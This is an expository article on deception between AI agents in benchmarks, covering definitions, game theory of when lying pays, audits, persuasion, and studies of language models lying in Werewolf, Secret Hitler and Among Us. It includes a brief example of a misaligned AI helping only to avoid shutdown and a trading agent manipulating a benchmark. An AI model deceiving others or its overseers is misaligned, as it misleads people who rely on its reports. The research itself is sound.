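# Rewarding and detecting deception in multi-agent benchmarks

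## Deception, honesty and the three meanings of reward

AI agents are programs that pursue a goal over many steps, such as searching the web, writing code or haggling over a price. Most now run on large language models, so they can talk to each other in ordinary language, and they often act for people or companies with different interests. When interests differ, an agent may gain by deceiving another, which means causing it to hold a false belief that benefits the deceiver.

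Researchers study this behaviour with benchmarks, which are standard tests that put different models into the same situation and rank them. A benchmark's designer decides whether the rules reward lying and, separately, what earns a model a high rank. That could be skill at deceiving or skill at getting others to tell the truth. The designer also needs a way to tell whether one agent deceived another or simply made a mistake.

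### A scout and a traveller

Each morning one of two roads to a market town, chosen at random, is open. A scout agent has seen both roads from the air. A traveller agent has seen neither and cannot check them, and it picks a road after hearing from the scout. The traveller earns 2 points if it arrives and 0 if it gets stuck. On nine days in ten the town is full of customers and the scout benefits from company, so it earns 3 points if the traveller arrives and 1 if it gets stuck. On the remaining days customers are few, and the scout earns 1 point if the traveller arrives and 3 if it gets stuck. Only the scout can tell which kind of day it is. Game theorists call this a mixed-motive game, because the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. They call the scout's messages cheap talk, because sending them doesn't reduce the scout's score or commit either player to anything.

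Suppose it is a lean day and the north road is open, but the scout reports that the south road is open. The scout's report is a lie, a statement that the speaker believes to be false. The traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) also requires that the speaker intend the hearer to believe the statement. If the traveller ignores the report and goes north, the scout has still lied but has deceived nobody, because deception requires the hearer to form a false belief. A lie can also turn out to be true. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner invents a hiding place for his comrade to mislead his interrogators, and the comrade happens to be there.

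The scout can get the same result without lying. It can truthfully report that it took the south road yesterday without trouble, and leave out the flood that came overnight. Philosophers call such a misleading truth a palter. The scout can also deceive by staying silent when the traveller announces that it will go south.

A broken promise is a lie only if the speaker never meant to keep it, and the lie is then about the speaker's own plans. Suppose the scout promised last night to wait at the fork and point the way, but does not turn up this morning. If it meant to come when it promised, it told no lie. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) treats unreliable promises as a problem of commitment, separate from communication. Its example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the players know everything about the game and still cannot rely on each other.

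The scout can also make an honest mistake. If it misreads its photograph, believes the south road is open and says so, its statement is false but not a lie. Many philosophers would not call it deception either.

The traveller ends up on the south road in all of these cases, and the lie and the mistake produce identical transcripts. Telling them apart requires establishing what the scout knew. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) does this for customer-service agents. Its benchmark, KnownLieBench, first uses a neutral question to confirm that the agent knows what a customer is owed. It then introduces a reason to deny the claim and scores what the agent tells the customer.

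Under the philosophical definition of lying, nobody can lie to something they take to be a non-person, and the encyclopedia's list of non-persons includes robots. Taken strictly, this definition means the scout could never lie to the traveller, so work on AI agents has to drop that requirement. The traditional definition of deceiving doesn't need to change, since it covers anything capable of having beliefs.

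### Two definitions of deception

Can a piece of software have beliefs, though, or intentions? Researchers have taken two routes around the problem.

Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, borrowed a functional definition from the study of animal signals. A sender deceives a receiver if three things hold:

1. The receiver registers something, Y, from the sender.
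2. The receiver responds in a way that benefits the sender and that would be appropriate if Y meant X.
3. X is not the case.

Kenton and colleagues made one change to the biologists' definition, which was to let Y be the withholding of a signal, so silence can count as deception. On the lean day, Y is the scout's report, X is an open south road, and the response is to go south, which earns the scout 3 points instead of the 1 it would have earned by telling the truth. The definition does not depend on what the scout believed or intended, because Kenton and colleagues wanted to avoid the difficulty of ascribing intent to an AI system. White lies also count, since the definition does not require the receiver to be worse off.

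The benefit clause separates deception from error, since a false signal that brings the sender nothing is an error. But a mistake can also benefit the sender by luck, so a scout that misreads its photograph on a lean day meets all three conditions. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) address this in *AI Deception* by looking for a pattern. The false signal should become more likely as it becomes more useful to the sender, it should recur in similar situations, and varying it in experiments should change what the receiver believes and does. One morning is therefore very little evidence. A scout that gets the road wrong only on lean days is deceiving the traveller, whereas one that gets it wrong on full and lean days alike is misreading its photographs. Chen and colleagues also apply the definition explicitly to one language model misleading another. However, they change the third condition to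 compare the receiver's belief with the sender's belief instead of with the facts, which makes the definition depend on the sender's state of mind again.

The causal definition describes deception in terms of belief and intent, each with a behavioural test meant to make it measurable. Ward, Everitt, Toni and Belardinelli set it out in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), and Sahbane, Ward and Åslund restate it compactly in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023). A sender deceives a target about a proposition if the sender intentionally causes the target's decision, the target falsely believes the proposition, and the sender does not believe it. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed it to be true and would have acted differently had it observed it to be false. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would become willing to switch to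 another policy once that outcome was guaranteed either way.

Sahbane and colleagues analyze a small war game in which the sender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. Only the sender knows its type. It defends or retreats, and the target sees this move before deciding whether to attack. The sender gets 2 for avoiding an attack and 1 for doing what suits its type, which is defending if strong and retreating if weak. The target gets 1 for attacking a weak sender or not attacking a strong one. In equilibrium, the sender always defends and the target attacks only if it sees a retreat. A weak sender gets 2 by defending, but if it honestly retreated it would be attacked and get only 1. The target therefore fails to attack a weak sender one time in ten, and it cannot do better.

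A weak sender that defends meets every condition for deception. The target has a false belief, since it holds back as it would if it had seen that the sender was strong, and would have attacked if it had seen that the sender was weak. The sender also has the required intent. If the target's decision were fixed at "do not attack", the weak sender would rather retreat and collect 3, so it defends in order to prevent the attack. The last condition, that the sender does not itself believe it is strong, holds for a rather thin reason. The sender defends whatever its type, so its conduct does not depend on being strong, and the belief test therefore does not credit it with that belief. Nobody lies, because nobody in this game makes a statement.

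The two definitions require different evidence. For the functional one, a researcher needs the message or the silence, the true state of the world, the receiver's action and some measure of the sender's gain, all of which a game can log. The causal definition also requires knowing what the sender would have done if the target's choice had been fixed, and what each side would have done had it seen the truth. This is easier to test in software than in people, because a researcher can often rerun the same situation with one input changed. Sahbane and colleagues checked every possible setting of their toy games by computer, but they warn that this may become intractable in larger games; proving intent is even harder with a language model.

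An earlier proposal falls between these two. It analyses the game itself, so a benchmark designer can apply this sort of analysis to a set of rules before any model has played under them. In *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022) define when a game gives one player, the sender, an incentive to deceive another, the target, about a hidden fact. It does so if, in equilibrium, the sender has an incentive to influence the target's decision, that incentive would disappear if the target could see the fact, and the target would then act differently. In their example, an AI system is equally likely to be aligned with human wishes or not, and a human decides whether to shut it down. The system gains 10 if it stays on and loses 10 if it is shut down, while its choice to help or not adds or subtracts only 1. A misaligned system therefore ends with 9 if it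 helps and stays on, but −9 if it doesn't help and is shut down. In the equilibrium they describe, both types help and the human never shuts the system down.

### Payoff, score and training reward

"Rewarding deception" can mean three things, and arguments about benchmarks go wrong when people confuse them. The in-game payoff is what an agent wins or loses under the rules of the environment. The benchmark score is the number researchers use to rank agents. The training reward is the signal that changes a model's behaviour through learning.

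The scout example shows how much these can differ. Suppose the traveller always follows the scout's report over 100 days, ten of them lean. A scout that always tells the truth earns 280 points, and the traveller arrives every day. A scout that lies on lean days earns 300, and the traveller arrives on 90 days. The traveller has no reason to stop listening, since guessing would get it there only half the time. The liar comes first if the researchers rank scouts by points, but the honest scout comes first if they rank them by how often the traveller arrives. Both rankings use the same game, in which lying on lean days earns the scout more points.

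Neither ranking changes the scout's behaviour unless somebody trains on it. A developer who trains a model on the points will push it towards lying on lean days, whatever the leaderboard measures. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, say that an agent's behaviour reflects the incentives in its training environments. They also point out that developers and users keep some finished models and discard others. So a benchmark score can act like a slow training reward if developers try to raise it.

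Experiments show the gap as well. *Evolving Deception* (2026) reports win rates and deception separately for agents in a bidding game. When the instructions explicitly allowed deception, the density of deception in GPT-5's bids rose from 0.64 to 0.78, while win rates stayed below 0.12. In a multi-turn version, one group of strong models won 80% of the time when the instructions did not mention deception and 66% when they allowed it. The extra deception would have moved these models down a leaderboard of wins and up a leaderboard of deceptive bids.

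The distinction also affects the functional definition, which depends on what counts as a benefit to the sender. Kenton and colleagues suggest lower loss or higher reward in training, or progress towards an objective inferred from the agent's behaviour in unfamiliar situations. A finished language model that plays the scout is no longer in training, and its 3 points are just text in its prompt. Calling them a benefit assumes that the model is trying to earn them. That is often plausible, but it needs checking, for example by changing the points and seeing whether the reports change.

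### Capability and propensity

Capability is how well an agent can deceive when it tries, and propensity is how often it deceives when free to choose. We can measure the scout's capability by telling it to send the traveller the wrong way and counting how often it succeeds. We can measure its propensity by explaining the points, leaving honesty out of the instructions, and counting how often it lies on lean days.

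Researchers can easily confuse a model's capability to deceive with a deceptive goal that arose within the model. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) discusses experiments by Thilo Hagendorff in which newer language models did much better than older ones at deception tasks. The result is evidence of capability, but the experiments cannot show that a deceptive goal arose within the model because the prompt supplied it.

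Recent benchmarks try to separate a model's capability to deceive from its propensity to do so. *Four Bridges* (2026) is a multi-agent game for measuring propensity in particular. *DecepEval* (2026) pairs a neutral version of each task with one that adds pressure, incentive, opportunity or conflict, over 1,532 instances. The inducements raised deception in all three families of tasks, even among models that rarely deceived in the neutral versions. Propensity therefore depends on the conditions, and a single percentage for "how deceptive" a model is will mislead. KnownLieBench separates lies that an incentive alone brings out from lies that the model tells under instruction. It also reports the effects of fine-tuning (further training) on the benchmark. A model graded on deception became more capable of it, as its lies succeeded more often in the honest-control dialogues, but its propensity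 did not increase, as it lied no more often when it had an incentive to.

Any benchmark that ranks agents by successful deception gives scores close to zero to both a scout that refuses to lie and a scout that lies badly. Most developers would want the scout that refuses, but the one that lies badly may only need a better underlying model to deceive successfully.

### Where the question comes from

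In 2020, Dafoe and colleagues set out a research agenda for a field they called cooperative AI, which studies how people and machines can find ways to improve their joint welfare. They saw the incentive to deceive as the fundamental problem of communication under mixed motives. They asked whether agents could trust each other to be honest when they had reasons to misrepresent, whether they could detect dishonesty, and whether norms or institutions could protect their channel. One direction they recommended was designing incentive-compatible rules, under which telling the truth is each agent's best strategy, given stated assumptions. They also asked for test environments that would help decide how AI systems should behave with respect to deception and threats.

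Much of this was still open five years later. Hammond and colleagues observed that researchers had paid a good deal of attention to AI systems deceiving humans, but that deception and manipulation between AI agents remained "under-explored". They reported some early warnings, including a trading agent that learned to manipulate a financial benchmark after researchers trained it to maximise profit.

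A benchmark designer can reward agents that deceive well or agents that get the truth out of others. In the scout's world, the first option means ranking scouts by how many travellers they send down the wrong road. The second means ranking travellers by how often a scout with a reason to lie tells them the truth, whether they get it by questioning, punishing or paying the scout. The second option still needs the lean days, because every traveller would get full marks if scouts never gained by lying.

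The second option is probably safer, but Dafoe and colleagues give a reason for caution. To communicate under mixed motives, an agent must learn to send messages that others take as honest and to tell which of their messages are deceptive. Both skills are just as useful to an agent that intends to coerce others. Dafoe and colleagues thought cheap talk might still favour cooperation on balance, because an agent can stop listening to a channel that doesn't benefit it.

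## When lying pays according to game theory

A liar gains nothing from a listener who ignores it. Game theorists make this precise with the idea of an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only its own. In this sense, lying is worthwhile if the liar still gains from it after the listener has adjusted. That depends on the payoffs and on what the rules let each side check, prove or punish.

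### Cheap talk

Suppose every day in the market town is a full day. The scout earns 3 points when the traveller arrives and 1 when the traveller gets stuck, so it would lose 2 points by lying successfully. The scout names the open road, the traveller takes it, and neither has a reason to change. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, use a case like this to answer economists who doubt that messages can be honest when sending them has no direct effect on the speaker's payoff. The listener acts on the message, and a misled listener's action can hurt the speaker. Farrell and Rabin call a statement self-signalling when the speaker wants the listener to believe it if and only if it is true.

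Now suppose every day is lean, so a successful lie gains the scout 2 points. If the traveller followed the reports, the scout would always name the closed road, and the traveller would do better to take the other road. A scout that expected this would switch to naming the open road. In the only stable outcome, the reports carry no information and the traveller ignores them. Game theorists call this babbling. The traveller guesses and averages 1 point a day, while the scout averages 2.

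The original game, with nine full days in ten, falls between these. The traveller keeps following the scout despite its lies on lean days because following earns 1.8 points a day on average and guessing earns 1. If the share of full days is p, following earns an average of 2p, so it beats guessing only when p is above one half. Once lean days outnumber full ones, the traveller stops listening and the scout's earnings drop from 3 points a day to 2.

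Interests can also conflict only partly. Suppose the scout knows how many crates the town will buy, anywhere from 0 to 100 with equal probability, and the traveller wants to load exactly that many. The scout gets to keep some of the leftovers, so it would like the traveller to load ten more than the town will buy. If the traveller believed exact numbers, the scout would add ten to each, and if the traveller subtracted ten, the scout would add twenty. The traveller therefore can't trust exact reports, but can still trust a vague one. Suppose the scout can say only "fewer than 30" or "more than 30", and the traveller loads the middle of the reported range, 15 or 65 crates. A scout that sees demand for 20 would like 30 crates loaded, and it tells the truth because 15 is closer to 30 than 65 is. At a demand of exactly 30, it is indifferent between the two messages.

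Sobel and Crawford (1982) proved in *Strategic Information Transmission* that equilibrium messages in such games always work this way, revealing only which interval the truth lies in. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, gives the maximum number of intervals when the truth is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the sender wants the receiver's action to be higher by a bias b, and losses grow with the square of the error. This is the largest whole number N for which 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1. A bias of 0.05 allows three intervals, and a bias of 0.1, as in the crates example, allows two. At 0.25 or above, only babbling is possible. A wider channel or a larger vocabulary does not change this limit.

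A scout that says "more than 30" withholds detail but doesn't deceive anyone. It could even say "80" when it sees 50 without deceiving the traveller, as long as the traveller has learned to read every number above 30 as "more than 30". A benchmark that counts false statements would record this as a lie, even though the traveller believes nothing false.

A speaker who makes a promise must still decide whether to keep it, so Farrell and Rabin also ask whether the promise is self-committing, meaning that the speaker would want to keep it if the listener believed it. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, two partners earn 7 each if both work hard and 6 each if neither does. If only one works hard, that partner earns 5 and the other earns 8. A promise to work hard is not self-committing, because each partner earns more by slacking whatever the other does.

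In Farrell and Rabin's stag hunt, two hunters earn 9 each by hunting stag together and 7 each by both hunting rabbits. If they split up, the rabbit hunter earns 8 and the stag hunter nothing. A promise to hunt stag is self-committing, but it isn't self-signalling, because a hunter who secretly plans to catch rabbits also gains if the other goes after stag. Robert Aumann argued that the promise is therefore not credible. Farrell and Rabin acknowledge that his argument has merit but suspect that talking would help the hunters anyway.

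### Audits and repeated play

The simplest way to make lying less rewarding is to punish it. A lie on a lean day gains the scout 2 points. Suppose an inspector checks reports after the trip and catches a lie with probability 0.4, and the environment then deducts a penalty of F points from the scout. Lying yields 2 − 0.4F more points than telling the truth on average, so the penalty must be at least 5 to remove the advantage. In general, the penalty must be at least the gain from lying divided by the probability of detection.

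This assumes that the scout keeps its gain when the inspector catches it. If the check comes before the traveller sets out, a detected lie gains nothing, and a penalty of 3 is enough. If the scout keeps its gain but the inspector also convicts an honest scout one time in ten, lying raises the chance of conviction by only 0.3, so the penalty must rise to about 6.7. An honest scout then loses about 0.67 points per report. A benchmark that uses an imperfect lie detector as its inspector penalises honest agents in the same way.

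Repeated play can deter lying without an inspector. Suppose honesty earns the scout 1 point a round, while a lie earns 3 once and nothing afterwards, because the traveller hires someone else. Let δ be the discount factor, the value today of a point earned next round. Honesty is then worth 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ), which matches or exceeds the 3 points from lying when δ is at least 2/3. The discount factor can also stand for the chance that the game continues after each round, and at 2/3 the scout can expect three rounds in total. If the traveller notices only 40% of lies, δ must be at least 0.83 for honesty to earn as much as lying.

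The threat disappears if everyone knows which round is the last. The scout has nothing to lose in that round, so it lies. A traveller that foresees this won't hire it for the last round, so the scout has nothing to lose in the round before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. So an experimenter changes the incentive to lie by telling the agents how many rounds they will play.

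Punishment has a different weakness in the original game, where it also hurts the traveller. A scout that is always honest averages 2.8 points a day. If the traveller ignores the scout for good after one lie, the scout averages 2, so the threat deters lying on lean days when δ is at least 0.71. But a traveller that ignores the scout has to guess, and averages 1 point a day instead of the 1.8 it would get by tolerating the lies. Both would gain if the traveller forgave the scout, and a scout that expects forgiveness has little reason to be honest.

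### Costly signals and evidence

A message is more believable when it would be harder to send if it were false. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) traces this idea in economics to Michael Spence's model of education. In this model, employers cannot see ability, but able workers find education easier, so they can get enough of it that less able workers would not find it worthwhile to match them.

The scout could offer to walk with the traveller, losing half a point on an open road and 3 points on a closed one. On a full day it goes along and earns 2.5, which beats the 2 it would average if the traveller guessed. On a lean day, leading the traveller down the closed road would earn it 3 − 3 = 0, so it stays at home and the traveller guesses. The traveller now averages 1.9 points a day instead of 1.8. The scout averages 2.45 instead of 3, mostly because it loses points on the walk even on days when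 it had no wish to lie. Sobel shows that such waste is typical of costly signalling, since every type of sender except the lowest must give up more than it would if the receiver already knew the truth.

Garrido-Merchán suggests that bandwidth, delay or a lost turn could serve as such costs between AI agents. A flat fee for every message would not help the traveller, though. On both kinds of day, the scout gains 1 point more from being believed than from leaving the traveller to guess, so the fee would discourage true and false reports equally.

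The scout could also offer proof. Suppose it owns a road whose condition is 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability, and the traveller pays a toll equal to the condition it expects. The scout can show a photograph of the road or stay silent, but it cannot forge a photograph. If silence meant nothing, the traveller would expect 2.5, so scouts with roads in condition 3 or 4 would show their photographs. Silence would then mean 1 or 2, an average of 1.5, so a scout with a road in condition 2 would show its photograph too. That leaves only condition 1, which the traveller can now infer from silence. This is the unravelling argument of Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, which Sobel sets out in general form.

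The argument works only if every sender wants to move the receiver's belief in the same direction, which isn't the case in the two-road game. On full days the scout shows the photograph of which road is open, and on lean days it withholds it. The traveller can then work out that the day is lean but not which road is open, so it has to guess. Forbidding lies therefore raises the traveller's average only to 1.9, the same as the costly signal did.

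Software agents have another option, because one program can inspect another before communicating with it. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) studied agents that commit to disclosing private information if the other agent makes a suitable commitment in return. A scout that fears competition on lean days could reveal the open road only to a traveller whose program rules out selling the same goods. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes the practical drawback that agents have to reveal their source code, which competing companies may refuse to do. Two agents may also implement their commitments in incompatible ways.

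### The revelation principle

A benchmark designer can go further and choose all the rules, which economists call mechanism design. Its basic result about honesty is the revelation principle. For any set of rules and any equilibrium that agents with private information play under it, there is another set of rules under which each agent reports its private information to the designer, truthful reporting is an equilibrium, and the outcome is the same for every combination of private information. Garrido-Merchán explains that the proof builds the agents' old strategies into the new rules.

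To apply this to the scout, we can put a broker between the two agents. The scout tells the broker which road is open and whether the day is full or lean, and the broker has promised to send the traveller the right way on full days and the wrong way on lean ones. The scout now has no reason to lie, because the broker already misdirects the traveller on lean days. The traveller arrives exactly as often as before, so "agents report truthfully" may mean only that they are honest with the designer.

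The principle also assumes that the designer can commit to how it will use the reports. If the broker might change its mind and help the traveller on a lean day, the scout would lie to the broker. The principle guarantees only that truth-telling is one equilibrium of the new rules, which may have others.

Some rules remove the incentive to lie. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. In Garrido-Merchán's example, a bidder values the item at 10 and the best rival bid is 7. Bidding 10 or 12 wins the item for 7, while bidding 5 loses it and forgoes a gain of 3. If the bidder instead values the item at 5, bidding 8 wins it at a loss of 2. No other bid does better than the bidder's true value, whatever the others bid, because a bidder's own bid affects whether they win but not the price they pay.

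The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism extends this to many items by charging each agent for the loss its presence causes the others. In an example with two items and three bidders, the charges total 7 points. Returning all the money to the bidders would generally give them a reason to misreport again, so a closed game among agents may not be able to use the mechanism unchanged.

### Persuasion by a sender who can commit

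The power to commit can also belong to the sender. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who earns 1 for every conviction and a judge who earns 1 for every correct verdict. Both initially put the probability of guilt at 0.3. With no evidence the judge always acquits, and with perfect evidence the judge convicts 30% of defendants.

The prosecutor can do better by committing in advance to a biased investigation. It incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones, so the probability of guilt after an incriminating result is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.3), or one half. That is just enough to convict, and the conviction rate rises to 60%. The judge knows how the investigation works but reaches the right verdict only 70% of the time, which is no better than acquitting everyone.

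Half of the convicted defendants are innocent, but the judge correctly believes that each has an even chance of being guilty. Garrido-Merchán calls the policy "a calibrated lie", though unlike the scout's lie, it doesn't produce a false belief. The policy depends entirely on commitment, because a prosecutor who could secretly alter results would report guilt every time, and the judge would start ignoring the reports.

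Senders with evidence that nobody can forge can sometimes do as well as senders who commit in advance to a disclosure policy. Kamenica (2019) describes a model, equivalent to the one with commitment, in which the sender publicly chooses how much it will learn and then decides which verifiable facts to reveal. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) considers senders who would suffer from full disclosure, such as an agent whose employer would use the information to drive down its terms. Under fairly general conditions, these senders can use voluntary disclosure to get almost any payoff that a committed policy would have given them. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) adds senders who privately choose which evidence to look for, so they can steer the search as well as withhold the results. Agents that must prove their claims can therefore still leave out information that matters.

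Lin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extended the study of persuasion to agents that learn by trial and error. In one task, a professor writes letters for students, a third of whom are strong. A company earns 1 for hiring a strong student and loses 1 for hiring a weak one, while the professor earns 1 for every hire. Honest letters would earn each side 1/3 per student. The professor does best by recommending every strong student and just under half of the weak ones, which earns the professor almost 2/3 per student and the company almost nothing.

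Their method adds obedience constraints to the sender's training. For every recommended action a and every alternative a′, the standard form of the constraint is

Σₛ P(s) φ(a|s) [w(s,a) − w(s,a′)] ≥ 0.

Here P(s) is the probability of state s, φ(a|s) is the probability that the sender recommends action a in that state, and w is the receiver's payoff. The receiver must do at least as well by following the advice as by taking any other action. If the professor recommends weak students with probability x, the constraint on "hire" becomes 1/3 − 2x/3 ≥ 0, so x can be at most one half.

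Senders trained with policy gradients, a standard learning method, ended in the babbling outcome, where no one was hired and no one earned points. Senders trained with the constraints learned the professor's best policy. Senders trained on the receiver's feedback, a method for cooperative teams, wrote honest letters.

Obedience alone therefore permits a good deal of deception. Lin and colleagues made the letters more honest by requiring the advice to benefit the receiver by some margin. Raising this margin, the right-hand side of the "hire" constraint, from 0 to 0.1 cuts x to 0.35, and raising it to 1/3 cuts x to 0. In their experiments, the sender's descriptions of strong and weak students grew further apart as the margin and the weight on the constraints increased, until the sender was very honest.

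But every point the company gains in this example comes at the professor's expense. The professor has its own reason to satisfy the basic constraint, since a company that ignores the professor's letters hires nobody, but not to accept the margin, which the researchers impose through training.

### Who pays for enforcement

A fine imposed by the environment makes the scout honest without any effort from the traveller. If the designer instead rewards the traveller for making the scout honest, the traveller must check reports, refuse to listen or offer payment. Each of these lowers someone's payoff, and the rules won't have a predictable effect until the designer decides who bears that loss.

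In the original game, a perfectly honest scout would raise the traveller's average by only 0.2 points a day, from 1.8 to 2. Rewarding the scout for honesty would leave the traveller with nothing. The scout needs 2 extra points to tell the truth on a lean day, and because the traveller can't tell which days are lean, it would have to give the scout 2 points for every safe arrival. Auditing can work if the environment collects the 5-point fine, but the traveller has to check 40% of reports, so auditing is worthwhile only if each check takes less than half a point from the traveller's score.

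A benchmark that ranks travellers by points will therefore often favour those that tolerate the lies, while ranking them by how many true reports they receive will favour a traveller that uses all its points on enforcement. Either ranking measures skill at getting the truth only if the designer has deliberately set how many points enforcement takes.

The traveller may not audit the scout's report even when doing so is easy. After the trip it has already arrived or got stuck, so checking the report gains it nothing that day. It would like the scout to expect an audit, but would rather not do one. Letting the traveller keep the fine would give it a reason to audit, but also a reason to accuse honest scouts.

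When several travellers benefit from a scout's honesty, each may wait for another to pay for it. If ten travellers use the same scout, honesty is worth 2 points a day to the group but only 0.2 to each traveller, so none would spend 1 point a day alone to secure it. Sanctions between players, which researchers have tried in the board game Diplomacy, raise the same problem, since each player may wait for another to impose them. Peer prediction pays agents for how well their answers predict other agents' answers, and whoever funds those payments bears the expense.

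Sometimes the receiver can enforce honesty at little loss to itself. Lin and colleagues note that the company could refuse to hire anyone, even when the letters satisfy the obedience constraints, to force the professor to reveal more later. Under the professor's best policy, the company earns almost nothing from hiring, while the professor would lose nearly 2/3 of a point per student if the company refused. The traveller is in a much weaker position because it would lose 0.8 points a day by ignoring its scout.

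### Several equilibria and imperfect players

Babbling is an equilibrium of every cheap-talk game, even when the players want the same thing. If the traveller ignores all reports, the scout gains nothing by making them informative, and if they are uninformative, the traveller is right to ignore them. Farrell and Rabin consider this absurd for people who share a language, because listeners start from the usual meaning of words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. Language models also share a language, but networks trained from scratch do not, and in the experiments by Lin and colleagues, a signal of 1 came to mean a strong student in some training runs and a weak one in others.

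A designer also cannot assume that agents will settle on the most informative equilibrium. Farrell and Rabin describe a job applicant, Sally, who knows which of two tasks is worth doing. She earns 3 if the firm hires her as a manager without learning which task it is, and 2 if she tells the firm first. In one equilibrium she tells, but this requires the firm to interpret every possible message, including "I won't tell you", as naming one of the tasks, whereas in ordinary English she could refuse to say.

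Real agents may also fail to follow their incentives. Farrell and Rabin observe that people seem to lie less than game theory suggests they should, and cite bargaining experiments in which people who could talk to each other did better than the theoretical maximum for self-interested players. Language models can instead lie more than the theory suggests. In the bidding game of *Evolving Deception*, GPT-5 kept deceiving even though it rarely won.

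Garrido-Merchán writes that an informative protocol survives training only if it is an equilibrium. This holds only if training reaches an equilibrium, and the same monograph lists theorems showing that broad classes of learners are not guaranteed to reach one. In its smallest example, two learners each control one number, x or y. One earns xy and the other loses the same amount, so the equilibrium is where both numbers are zero. If both start at 0.5 and improve at the same time in small steps, their distance from the equilibrium grows from 0.707 to 0.907 in fifty steps. If one learner anticipates the other's next step, the distance falls to 0.502 instead. The payoffs are identical in both runs, so how agents learn can change their behaviour even when the reward for lying stays the same.

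## Hidden-role games that pay some players to deceive

In a hidden-role game, a few players secretly work against the rest, and they usually lose if the rest find out who they are. The party games Werewolf (also called Mafia) and Secret Hitler work this way, as does the video game Among Us. Researchers have turned all three into tests for language models.

In a hidden-role game, the secret minority wants the opposite of what everyone else wants. The theory of cheap talk implies that the other players should ignore whatever the minority says, but they can't because they don't know who belongs to it. They also have reason to listen, since most speakers are on their side and the majority has to share information to win.

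### One round of Werewolf

*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform where language models play each other at several games, including eight-player Werewolf. Two players are Werewolves and know each other. The other six, a Seer, a Doctor and four Villagers, form the village and know only their own roles. The village wins by voting out both Werewolves, and the Werewolves win once they are as numerous as the village.

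Suppose Ada and Ben are the Werewolves, Cleo is the Seer and Dan is the Doctor. At night, Dan chooses one player to protect. He can't choose himself or the player he protected the night before. Cleo chooses to learn Ben's role. Ada and Ben choose to kill Finn, a Villager Dan didn't protect. In the morning, the moderator announces Finn's death and his role. The seven survivors discuss what happened, speaking in turn for at most two rounds, and then vote on whom to exile. If the vote is tied, they exile nobody.

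Cleo says that she is the Seer and that Ben is a Werewolf. Ben falsely answers that he is the real Seer and that Cleo is the Werewolf. Ada tells no lie, but asks why a real Seer would expose herself on the first day. Two Villagers side with Ben and Ada, and the group exiles Cleo by four votes to three. The moderator then reveals Cleo's role, so everyone knows that Ben lied.

Ben's lie still helps his team. Suppose the Werewolves kill someone every night, starting with Cleo if she survives the vote, and the village can only guess at random when it looks for Ada. If the village had exiled Ben on the first day, it would have had two more votes to find her, one among five players and one among three. Its chance of winning would have been 1/5 + 4/5 × 1/3, or 47%. After the lie, it exiles Ben on the second day and has one guess among three players, a 33% chance. *Game Arena* instructs models to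 put the team's victory above their own survival, so Ben has good reason to lie.

Secret Hitler centers on elections and policies rather than killing. In the five-player version, three liberals face a fascist and Hitler, who know each other's roles. Each round, a president nominates a chancellor and everyone votes. If the vote passes, the president secretly draws three policy cards, discards one and hands the others to the chancellor, who enacts one of them. The liberals win by enacting five liberal policies or killing Hitler. The fascists win by enacting six fascist policies, or by getting Hitler elected chancellor once three are in force. A chancellor who enacts a fascist policy can claim that both cards were fascist, which is sometimes true because the draw is random.

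In Among Us, crewmates do tasks around a map while impostors try to kill them unseen. When someone reports a body, the survivors discuss and vote on whom to eject. The crew wins by finishing its tasks or ejecting every impostor, and the impostors win when there are as many of them as crewmates.

### What the deceivers say

Language models in these games seldom tell outright lies. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 text-based games of Among Us with four to eight players, all of them Llama 3.2. They had Gemini sort the deceptive statements by type. Equivocation, meaning vague or noncommittal talk, made up 91.2% of them, outright falsehoods 2.2%, and concealment 0.7%. The rest were missing or unclassifiable.

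None of these types predicted who won. The odds ratio for equivocation was 1.00, so an extra vague statement left the odds of winning unchanged. The number of impostors and the number of ejections mattered far more. Equivocation rose with the number of ejections (correlation 0.57), which Milkowski and Weninger interpret as a response to suspicion. But a game with more ejections usually has more meetings, so players make more statements of every kind.

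The 91.2% figure needs some care because the classifier also labelled the crewmates' speech. One of the examples of equivocation is "I was near Storage earlier, but I didn't really see what happened." An impostor might say this to hide a murder, but a crewmate who saw nothing might also say it.

*Evaluating Large Language Models in a Complex Hidden Role Game* (Bauer, 2026) tested five open-weight models at Secret Hitler. After each round, a separate model guessed the player's role from what the player had said and done. A wrong guess or "unknown" counted as a full success for the deceiver, and confusing the fascist with Hitler counted as half a success. The stronger reasoning models did worse than Llama 3.3 70B on this measure, partly because fragments of their private reasoning leaked into the public chat. The measure also favours players that say little, since the guessing model will answer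 "unknown" when it has no evidence.

### How well the others catch them

*WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) scores the production and detection of deception separately over 100 games of Werewolf. After each public statement, the speaker privately labels it honest or deceptive. Every other player also labels it and rates how suspicious the speaker seems. When listeners called a statement deceptive, the speaker had also labelled it deceptive 72% of the time. Listeners caught only 48% of the statements that speakers had labelled deceptive, and their overall accuracy was 52%.

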